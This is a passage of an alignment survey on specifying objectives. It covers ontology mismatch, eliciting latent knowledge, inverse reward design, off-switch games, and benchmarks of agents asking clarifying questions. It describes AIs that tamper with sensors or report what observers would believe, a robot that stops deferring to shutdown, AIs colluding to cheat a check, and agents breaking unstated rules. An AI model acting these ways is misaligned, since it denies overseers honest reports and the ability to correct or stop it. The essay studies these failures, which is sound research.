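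A critic answered that developers decide what training rewards, and that if half of the training examples concern good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs. The defender replied with the example of a system whose intended goal is to make diamonds but whose actual goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds is the best way to achieve its actual goal, it makes diamonds and earns the same reward as a system with the intended goal. Training can therefore reward the right answer about Alice whatever the motive behind it.

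*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack M. Davis, gives the optimistic side a good reply. Its optimist, Simplicia, says that people only need AI to compute nice behaviour, just as an actress playing a drunk doesn't need to be drunk as long as she stays in character. The pessimist, Doomimir, compares AI to a con man who repays a $5 loan because he hopes to borrow more.

Simplicia also points out that networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits well even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. She wonders why flawed human ratings should then be catastrophic. But when every rater makes the same mistake, as with the hovering robot hand, the most common label is wrong and more ratings won't help.

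Yudkowsky and Soares have since put still more weight on motivation, arguing in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that a system's drives are only loosely related to what its developers trained it for. The earlier reply applies here too, since developers who see the wrong behaviour can change the training. Davis's characters discuss a game in which an agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure, which is what people would have to do with a system too powerful to correct afterwards.

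### Which disputes evidence could settle

Researchers can test whether models judge everyday outcomes as well as people do. Barnett offered to bet on this in 2023, and later models have strengthened his position. Researchers can also search for the outcomes a model scores highest and have people inspect them, but scores that hold up under one search may still fail under a much stronger one.

Another commenter who shared MIRI's view said they would change their mind if someone built a language model that nobody could talk into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. This is a good test because the people attacking the model act as an optimiser, searching for the rare inputs on which its conduct fails. Withstanding that search would be much stronger evidence than knowing what to do about a flat tyre.

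Motivation is harder to test from the outside, although experiments on models that knowingly cheat provide some evidence. The commenter who set out MIRI's view at length imagined a computer that predicts human text by simulating the physics of the whole universe. It would answer the question about Alice just as a person would, but it would represent only particles, with no concept of human welfare that anyone could find and make into a goal. Language models surely don't work like that, but their answers alone can't prove it. Researchers have to examine a model's internal representations to find out whether it has a usable concept of what people want.

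## Whether human concepts can be found and used inside a machine's model of the world

People state their objectives in terms of trees, health or fairness. A machine that predicts the world well might use other units, such as the positions of atoms or patterns with no name in any language. Its knowledge would then not help with an objective about trees until someone worked out which parts of its model correspond to a tree. Researchers call this *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or machine uses to represent the world. It threatens premise 3 because the machine may lack the person's concepts, and premise 4 because the machine may have them without anyone being able to identify them.

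### The first instruction

In *Alignment as Translation* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth treats connecting human concepts to a machine's model of the world as the central problem of AI alignment. He imagines computing power and data becoming ever cheaper, until software can predict the physical world in almost perfect detail. The software could calculate the air vibrations when someone says "cat" and model every cell of a cat, but nothing in it would connect the sound to the animal. People would still need an interface for telling it what they want.

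A commenter asked why an AI would model the world at such a low level, when people use concepts at many levels at once. Wentworth replied that an AI's higher-level concepts make translation easier only if they resemble human ones. He saw no reason to expect such a resemblance, except where the structure of the world leads everyone to the same concepts.

He considers five ways to translate human concepts into the machine's terms and compares each to translating English into Korean. People can translate by hand, as programmers do, but this is slow and prone to error. Even a programming language like Python has no built-in representation of an oak tree. Better tools would help, as a dictionary helps a translator. But the dictionary would need a formal definition of "tree" based on low-level measurements, and anyone who could write that would already be close to automating the translation.

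Teaching by example is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know that they are supposed to be learning a language. The way a machine generalises from examples in effect specifies how to translate, and it may not match what people have in mind. Using incentives, as in reinforcement learning, is like paying the Korean speakers whenever they happen to translate correctly, which requires someone to recognise a correct translation. Wentworth considers having one group translate into Korean and another translate back, and rewarding both if the result matches the original. A commenter pointed out that two AIs might cheat by having one write the instructions down somewhere and the other read them out.

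The remaining option is to have the AI translate, which Wentworth expects to happen eventually. He objects that this is circular, because to build a machine that turns what people want into low-level specifications, someone must first give it a low-level specification of that task. In the analogy, somebody has to say "please learn this language" in Korean before the lessons can start. Wentworth still counts this as real progress, since people need to translate only one phrase and can use examples for the rest. But they must get that phrase right without the AI's help.

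### Whether testing can repair a bad first translation

In the discussion of the essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that an imperfect first translation is acceptable if people can recover from its mistakes. He would give the AI an undo button and make it act slowly, much as engineers build shutdown systems into nuclear power plants. "Undo" and "slowly" need translating too, but that may be easier than translating everything people value. Shah thought this might eliminate about 95 per cent of the problems. People could then use the system to help design one that eliminates 99 per cent, and so on. Whenever an attempt failed, they would unplug the system and start again.

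Wentworth doubted that such a system could compete commercially, because "slowly" means slowly enough for a person to double-check. His main reply was that most of the value and most of the danger lie in rare cases. He guessed that solving 95 per cent of the problems might yield a tenth of the value, and that this limited product might help its makers reach only 96 per cent, then 96.5. He compared Shah's plan to using a dictionary that is 95 per cent accurate to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help. A slightly wrong request may get the right answers for a long time before it fails badly, and there is no way to tell from the dictionary which request was wrong.

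Shah answered that people learn what they need to know by trying things and seeing whether the system did what they wanted. Each trial does add information, but trials can easily miss a rare failure, just as spot checks miss the few candidates that an objective badly overrates. People can learn from later failures and correct the fault if the failures are mild, but even one irreversible failure would put them in the situation Wiener warned about.

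Shah accepted that his method doesn't remove the circularity, and said he had no good argument against Wentworth's view that the gains would keep getting smaller. Wentworth based his estimate mostly on his experience trying to automate things in industry, so it isn't strong evidence either.

### What examples leave open

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) made a more precise case against teaching by example. It responds to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more capable machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky had said that such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at recognising expressions and would not make such an obvious mistake.

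Yudkowsky imagines a small set of labelled pictures, with three smiles as positive examples and various frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. A machine could count a molecular smiley face as a smile or not, and either choice would fit every label. More examples narrow the options slowly. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into two groups. Each label rules out half of the remaining ways, so labels alone single out one category only after someone has labelled every possible image. A learner that manages with fewer labels must favour some categories from the start, and the labels can't guarantee that it favours the human ones.

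This proves that learners need a bias, but not that they will have the wrong one. Networks trained on a tiny fraction of possible images recognise cats well in new images, so their bias must partly match ours.

Yudkowsky also argues that people's purposes decide the borderline cases, and better learning does less to answer this argument. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone choosing a goal for a superintelligence would not want painted smiles to count. Similarly, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece can't settle whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody there was on life support. In such cases, people may not have an answer for the machine to learn.

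### Values about things nobody observes

People also care about things that they can't observe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth represents a person as an agent whose model of the world consists mostly of *latent* variables, which the agent infers from what it observes. Someone may see a stranger smile, for instance, but has to infer whether the stranger is happy. If Z stands for the latent variables and u(Z) for how good they make the world, the person chooses actions by

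E[u(Z) | what the person has observed],

which is an estimate made with the person's own model. But the person wants u(Z) itself to be high, and not just the estimate.

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures. The pictures of another world include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people mind genocide only when it appears in the news.

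Telling the AI to aim for u(Z) doesn't solve the problem, because Z belongs to the person's model of the world. Someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, which an accurate model would not contain. The machine predicts badly if it adopts the person's model, but if it keeps its own, the objective may refer to nothing. Wentworth grants that concepts like "tree" are less prone to this problem. Trees recur in many places, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien would have reason to notice them. It is less clear that an alien would have reason to notice fairness.

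### A model fluent in both languages

Even if a machine has the right concepts, people may not be able to use them. In *The steering problem*, Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip paper, asks whether someone given human-level abilities as a black box can write a program that is as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. He considers an AI that has to organise an academic conference. Its designers could try to specify what makes a conference good, but their requirements are too complex and varied. If the AI imitated successful organisers, it would never do better than they do. If it maximised people's satisfaction, a superficial survey would produce a conference optimised for the survey, and a thorough one would cost a great deal.

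Christiano's later example is a language model trained on plenty of English and Klingon text, with no translations between them and no bilingual speakers. It becomes fluent in both, so it should be able to translate, but nobody can judge whether its translations are right. If one model translates "qapla" as "great success" and another as "minor success", sentences containing the word could help settle the question, but only with agreement on what the rest of each sentence means. If asked to complete a report of what researchers concluded about a Klingon phrase, the model would at best predict their conclusion, which might be wrong. Methods for translating without matched texts exist, but Christiano doesn't think they fully solve the problem. He expects the problem to become common as models learn things that no human knows.

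### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version with higher stakes. An AI controls the machinery of a vault that contains a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose forecast video looks best to people. The chosen plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it could not forecast the video. People would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

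To do so, they could train a *reporter*, an extra network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions, on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
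- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the data better. When the search finds a plan that fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

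Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, and they find a counterexample to each one they propose. For example, penalising complicated reporters can fail when the predictor is large. The penalty counts against the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the human simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the direct translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor's terms get further from ours, so beyond some point the penalty favours the human simulator.

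Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general limit on training a system to report its own beliefs. Suppose an evaluator judges every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. A training method that considers only behaviour, and has no preference among systems that perform optimally, may then produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator.

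The first result rules out a guarantee, but real training methods favour some solutions over others and might favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and machine share the same variables, so a machine could have all our concepts and still not answer honestly in terms of them.

### Whether models already share our concepts

Ontology mismatch may mainly be a problem for machines that learn about the world without people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they need human concepts to predict it well. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought language models might work mostly with human concepts, but might also do some of their thinking in ways that are "quite alien".

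Much of the recent evidence concerns the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from images. A network turns each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that gives the input a position in a space, with similar inputs usually close together. If two models arrange their points in the same pattern, a program should be able to align them without being given any matching pairs.

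This resembles the Klingon problem, and researchers have solved it for some pairs of text models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a translator trained without any matched pairs. It learned to produce points that another network could not tell from the target model's own, and to recover the original point after translating there and back. In tests on text similar to its training data, the translated point was closest to its true match among 8,192 candidates at least 82 per cent of the time for every pairing of five models, and nearly always for many of them. On medical records, the success rate was 100 per cent for some pairings but 1 per cent for another.

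Images and text are harder to match. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligned image models with language models, again without matched pairs. Given 1,000 captions for an image, their method would rank about 154 above the right one on average, compared with 500 by chance and fewer than one for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million matched pairs. A few matched pairs improve the alignment considerably, and with enough of them even a simple map can work well. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), a single scaled rotation matched radiographs to their written reports 77 to 80 per cent of the time.

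In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that image and text models share only broad categories. For each item, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in an image model and in a text model, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was 13.5 per cent in a collection of 1,024 items but 0.8 per cent in one of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model may pick a car in the same pose, while the text model picks a caption about the same model of car.

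Similarity measures can also exaggerate how alike models are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score as more alike even when their representations are unrelated. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, although models still agreed on which items are near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models also agree to some extent on the links that join a whole collection together, but much less on the distances between items.

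Those distances and fine distinctions may matter for an objective. Two models can both separate healthy people from sick ones but differ on which of two patients is closer to health, and an optimiser will act on that difference. However, these studies compare models with one another, not with people. Comparing images with text is also a demanding test of the reply, because language models learn about health and fairness from the same kind of text people use to discuss them.

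A more direct test is to look for a human concept inside a model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues, who used no labels to find directions in language models' internal activity that carry information about whether statements are true. The paper proposes to draw on such knowledge by training a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that in use it can answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. But where people already know the answers, a direction that tracks the truth looks the same as one that tracks what people believe. Researchers would need cases where people's beliefs are wrong to tell which kind they had found.

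### Less capable and more capable systems

*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* (2022) describes two problems in translating a person's aims into a system's terms. In the first, the system understands less than the person does, and in the second it understands more. The essay argues that ordinary progress in AI will solve most of the first problem. It illustrates the second with rats, whose brains represent objects as human brains do. Nobody knows how to translate a rat's view of the world into human terms, and the gap between people and a superhuman machine might be similar.

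Wentworth's circularity is largely no longer a problem for systems that understand no more than their users. Someone can now ask a language model in English to turn an aim into a reward function, without first writing a low-level specification of that request. Models first learned the concepts from text, and training on human judgements, by methods like the one used to train the backflip, then taught them to act on requests. Wentworth thought examples or incentives were unlikely to be enough, which was too pessimistic for everyday requests.

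The first translation is still imperfect, because the model was trained on people's judgements and inherits their mistakes. Shah's approach works well where people can see the result. If a model writes a faulty reward for stacking Lego blocks, people can watch the robot flip the block over, explain what is wrong and ask the model for a new reward.

When a system knows more than its users, getting it to understand a request is no longer the main difficulty. The AI in the vault may have the concept of a diamond and understand the question, yet give the answer that a person watching the video would give. People would need the knowledge they are asking for to check that answer, so a version of Wentworth's circle remains. The 2022 essay assumed that models lagged behind people in every respect, which is no longer true.

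Developers can push this limit back. Christiano and colleagues suggest having people operate the vault, try to fool others who are watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the observers would get these cases wrong, so training would penalise it. But a reporter could still do well in training by checking for every trick a person might think of, and would then miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

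## Working out what a person means by inference and by asking

A machine that has the concept of winning at chess still has to find out whether a particular player wants to win. It can infer this from what the player does and says, or it can ask. Premise 3 depends on how well one or both of these methods work.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal an objective

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. Most versions assume that people act almost optimally and that their mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things, planning too few steps ahead and giving in to temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone doesn't contain enough information for a machine to learn both what people want and how they err.

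They describe a person by a reward function R, which captures what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The machine observes only the resulting policy π, so any explanation that satisfies

p(R) = π

fits the evidence. Suppose a chess player usually makes strong moves. Perhaps the player wants to win and plays well. The moves fit equally well if the player wants to lose and is extremely bad at it, or wants nothing and would make the same moves whatever the reward. In fact every reward function fits, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces π. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof already gives the machine perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

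Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and the absurd explanations do well on this measure. A sensible account of the player has to separate wants from a long list of biases, while "wants nothing and does π" needs only π and a few extra symbols. Any sensible account also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and acts against those wants. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the sensible account short.

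A machine needs assumptions about people's wants or errors that it cannot learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

### Borrowing the assumptions from human writing

Russell doubted that the result mattered much in practice. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong replied, in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, that he had tried to lose to his young daughter and sometimes failed because she missed the opportunity he had left her. A weak move can be a mistake by a player who wants to win or a deliberate choice by one who wants to lose, and the move alone doesn't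 show which it is.

Armstrong proposes getting the missing assumptions from language models, because human writing is full of them. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that Kasparov had made a poor queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

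This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the model uses assumptions from outside the observed behaviour. A commenter got the same sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, but a wide range of unhelpful ones from the original version. The assumptions behind the answers may therefore depend on who gave the feedback and what OpenAI told them to look for.

Another commenter objected that people rarely write down their real goals, and describe them badly when they do. He suggested that the model instead predict what someone with each possible goal would do, and keep the goals for which the predictions match the person's actual behaviour. An older method applies similar reasoning to the objectives that people write for machines.

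### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to treat a written reward as evidence, rests on a normative assumption of its own: designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The machine can then work backwards from the stated reward to the true one:

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

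Here w is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights on features such as the number of grass squares crossed. P(w) is how plausible the candidate was before the machine received the stated reward, and the left-hand side is how plausible it is afterwards. The list φ counts the features in the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, so w·φ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward. The number β reflects how reliable the designer is, and at 0 the designer picks rewards at random. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, each with its own φ. Dividing by it gives the probability that a designer who wants w would have written this reward. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

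In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice designs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, and it later meets lava. Suppose she gives −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. Her formula also happens to give −1 for lava, which she never thought about. On the training map, the robot can cross four squares of dirt or two of grass, and it takes the dirt. Suppose also that three candidates for what Alice truly wants were equally plausible at the start:

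| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she wrote | −1 | −3 | −1 | −4 | −6 | 47% |
| Lava is bad | −1 | −3 | −5 | −4 | −6 | 47% |
| Grass is fine | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | 6% |

The last column follows from setting β to 1 and supposing that Alice could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. If she wants the robot to avoid grass, the probability that she writes the reward she did is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. If she doesn't mind grass, it is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 0.12. Scaling these gives the percentages in the table. Alice's reward is good evidence about grass, but it doesn't distinguish between the two candidates that differ only on lava, because the training map had no lava.

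The robot now has to choose between two squares of lava and a detour over six squares of dirt. Taken literally, Alice's reward gives −2 for the lava and −6 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. Averaging over the candidates gives the lava route

0.532 × (−2) + 0.468 × (−10) = −5.7,

which still beats −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst candidate, under which the lava costs 10 and the detour 6, and it goes round. The inference shows the robot what it doesn't know, but the caution comes from the planning rule.

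In simulations, a robot using this method reliably avoided lava when it had a direct signal for each type of terrain. It did less well when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. Planning for the worst makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a candidate close to the truth. Without the second row of the table, the robot would have crossed the lava even when planning for the worst.

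*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states a further assumption, that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. This is a strong version of premise 1. If Alice does know, a much easier solution is for the robot to ask her about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

### Machines that defer, and when they stop

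In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn it from what the person does, and has a reason to consult them. This is a mathematical version of Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who knows what they want will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot defers because the person has information it lacks about what the action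 is worth.

This reason disappears as the robot learns. Once it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the person also makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, waiting is worth only 9.4, and the robot goes ahead without asking. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*, in which the robot stops deferring when it has nothing left to learn. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error.

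A machine that knows exactly what someone wants doesn't need an off switch, but the 99 per cent is only the machine's own confidence that it knows. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a machine that starts with the wrong assumptions about human error can become just as confident in the wrong objective, and may stay that way however much of the person's behaviour it observes. When the person reaches for the switch, the machine will treat this as another of the person's mistakes.

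Even a perfectly rational person may not be worth consulting every time. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a machine helps someone delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the machine knows which version the deletion code suits. The person can only approve or refuse the code, without seeing it. In games like this, the best joint plan can be for the machine to act without asking. A language model could ask which version is running, which this machine cannot do.

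### What language models fill in

Systems that infer intentions from text are older than today's chatbots. Tambwekar and colleagues reported in 2022 that their system could identify goals and constraints in people's descriptions better than the average person. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues had language models interview users about what they wanted. More recent studies often test whether a model can handle a harder case, in which a request leaves out something important and nobody tells the model that anything is missing.

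*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. It used 60 plausible requirements, twenty for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. The main prompts each stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the other ten. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. This share was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9 per cent for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and newer ones probably guess better. But updates can also make a model's guesses worse, and they were almost twice as likely to cause a large drop on unstated requirements as on stated ones.

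A model can't ask about a gap it doesn't notice. Developers can look for gaps by having a model answer several times and checking whether the answers disagree, but *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that this often fails. For 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of short programming tasks with vague descriptions, depending on the model and the test, all ten programs a model wrote were equivalent. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they rarely raise the ambiguity when simply answering.

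Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, observed similar behaviour in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They collected 176 cases in which researchers had rephrased a query after seeing an agent's answer and added missing information, most often the scope, such as a period or place. They then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions. The resulting reports met fewer of the original needs, although their citations were no less accurate. The three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4, usually showed no sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. A user could easily miss this failure, because a report that answers the wrong question can still be well cited.

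Missing limits on what an agent may do are especially easy to overlook, because the agent can finish the job without them. In *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models attempted 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions removed, in 20,160 runs. Agents completed 13.8 per cent of tasks when the goal was missing and 77.5 per cent when the constraints were missing. The second rate was about the same as with full instructions, but all of those completed runs broke a rule. The design partly explains this, because the agents had to follow rules that nobody had told them, and their questions received no reply. But they rarely asked about the rules. Huang and colleagues estimate that giving full information to the agents that did ask would have raised the success rate from 0 to only 3.2 per cent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also reports agents acting on the wrong target,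 or beyond what the user intended, after harmless but vague instructions.

### When models ask, and what they gain

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, designed 300 database and programming tasks that agents could almost never complete by guessing. Each task has three to five gaps, many of which the agent can discover only as it works. A database question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a race without saying how quick they must be. The agent can question a simulated person, who answers only if the question addresses one of the gaps. With all the information supplied, four models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5 to 39 per cent of the database tasks and 1 to 9 per cent of the programming tasks. These scores understate how well the models asked,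 because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where its questions addressed 61 per cent of the gaps.

Gaps in ordinary work are often less severe. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two pieces of information from existing tasks, including some that an agent could work out for itself. On the coding tasks, models differed greatly in how often they asked:

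| Model | Runs with a question | Solved with full instructions | Solved with details removed | Solved with details removed and a chance to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 93% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 87% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 recovered everything it had lost, while the models that seldom asked recovered little or nothing. How often a model asks also depends on the set-up. On office tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 per cent of Pu and colleagues' runs, but in only 23 per cent of sessions in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used tasks from the same benchmark. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, its questions fell from 186 to 124 over 300 runs, and the average gain from asking fell from 23.3 points to 16.7. When they told it that the user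 was there waiting, it asked 266 questions, but the gain rose only to 25.6 points.

Telling a model to ask more questions can backfire. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with several valid readings, asked by a simulated user who had one reading in mind. By default, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to answer at once. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. An instruction to ask about any ambiguity cut this to 0.28 but raised the average number of repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions fell from 32 to 25 per cent. With a more careful prompt, refined on 600 earlier conversations, the share was 39 per cent.

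Training a model to ask good questions may work better than instructing it to. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the right answer. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asks for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and is right 84 per cent of the time about whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues found that training a smaller model to ask good questions in one domain, either databases or code, also helped it in the other.

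Newer models still struggle when ordinary users phrase the request. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. A language model played 44 users, such as retirees and students, and put each task in that user's words. The average completion score was 0.69 with the original instructions and 0.44 when the simulated users gave them. Unstated requirements were the main cause in only 17 per cent of the cases that lost points. In 60 per cent, the agent acted on what the user had said but got some of it wrong, and in another 11 per cent it stopped because the user had asked it to, which the scoring counted as a failure. Much of the drop therefore did not come from failing to find out what the person wanted. But only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had left out, and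 forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question didn't raise its score.

Most of these studies rely on simulated users, who have a fixed list of wants and can state any of them when asked. Real people often discover their criteria only when they see the outputs. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with 451 real people, in which simulated users gave more complete information at the start. Real requests may be harder than those in the tests. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that in real use its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

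### The typical person and this one

A model can do well on many of these tests just by knowing what people usually mean. Suppose nine readers in ten want a summary at the top of a report. A model that always writes one will be right 90 per cent of the time without learning anything about any reader. It will also be wrong every time for the tenth reader, and you can't see that from an average score.

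*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically align language models with the preferences of a population, although individuals differ widely. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 had to infer people's unstated preferences from past conversations and were right 40 to 55 per cent of the time. Across the models tested, accuracy was lower for preferences that went against a stereotype, which is some evidence that models rely on stereotypes when they guess. *AdaptArena* (2026) tried to rebuild the profiles of ten invented users from their behaviour alone and recovered 52 per cent of their preferences. Conversation can reveal more, and *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that models can use it to draw out hidden preferences, but with very uneven success.

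A guess based on what people typically want matches a particular person's intended objective if that person would approve of the result, however the model made the guess. This will often be true for a travel itinerary or a short program. Such a guess is a weaker basis for an objective that an optimiser will pursue for a long time on one person's behalf, because the same errors keep affecting people with unusual wants instead of cancelling out.

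People with unusual preferences are also the most likely to be affected by the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, which is that behaviour alone doesn't show which actions reflect what a person wants and which are mistakes. A model that takes its assumptions from human writing will tend to assume that a person wants what most people want, and so treat unusual behaviour as a mistake. Someone who gives away most of their savings, or plays chess to lose, may seem to be making a mistake. One question would often clear this up, but the model will ask it only if it gives enough weight to the possibility that the person is atypical.

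## Language models as authors of reward functions

Once a model has inferred what a person wants, or asked them, it still has to express that in a form an optimiser can use. The most literal test of premise 4 is to describe a task in a sentence or two and have a language model write the reward function as code. Code easily meets two of the three requirements for optimisation, because it can score any state of a simulation and takes very little compute to run. It may still fail the third, which is to correctly rank the kinds of behaviour the search ends up finding.

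### How the loop works

Most systems of this kind repeat the same cycle:

1. A person describes the task in words. The system adds the part of the simulator's code that names the quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingers.
2. A language model writes one or more candidate reward functions.
3. A learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each candidate.
4. The system compares the agents and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
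5. The language model receives that reward's code with a report on the training, and writes a new batch.

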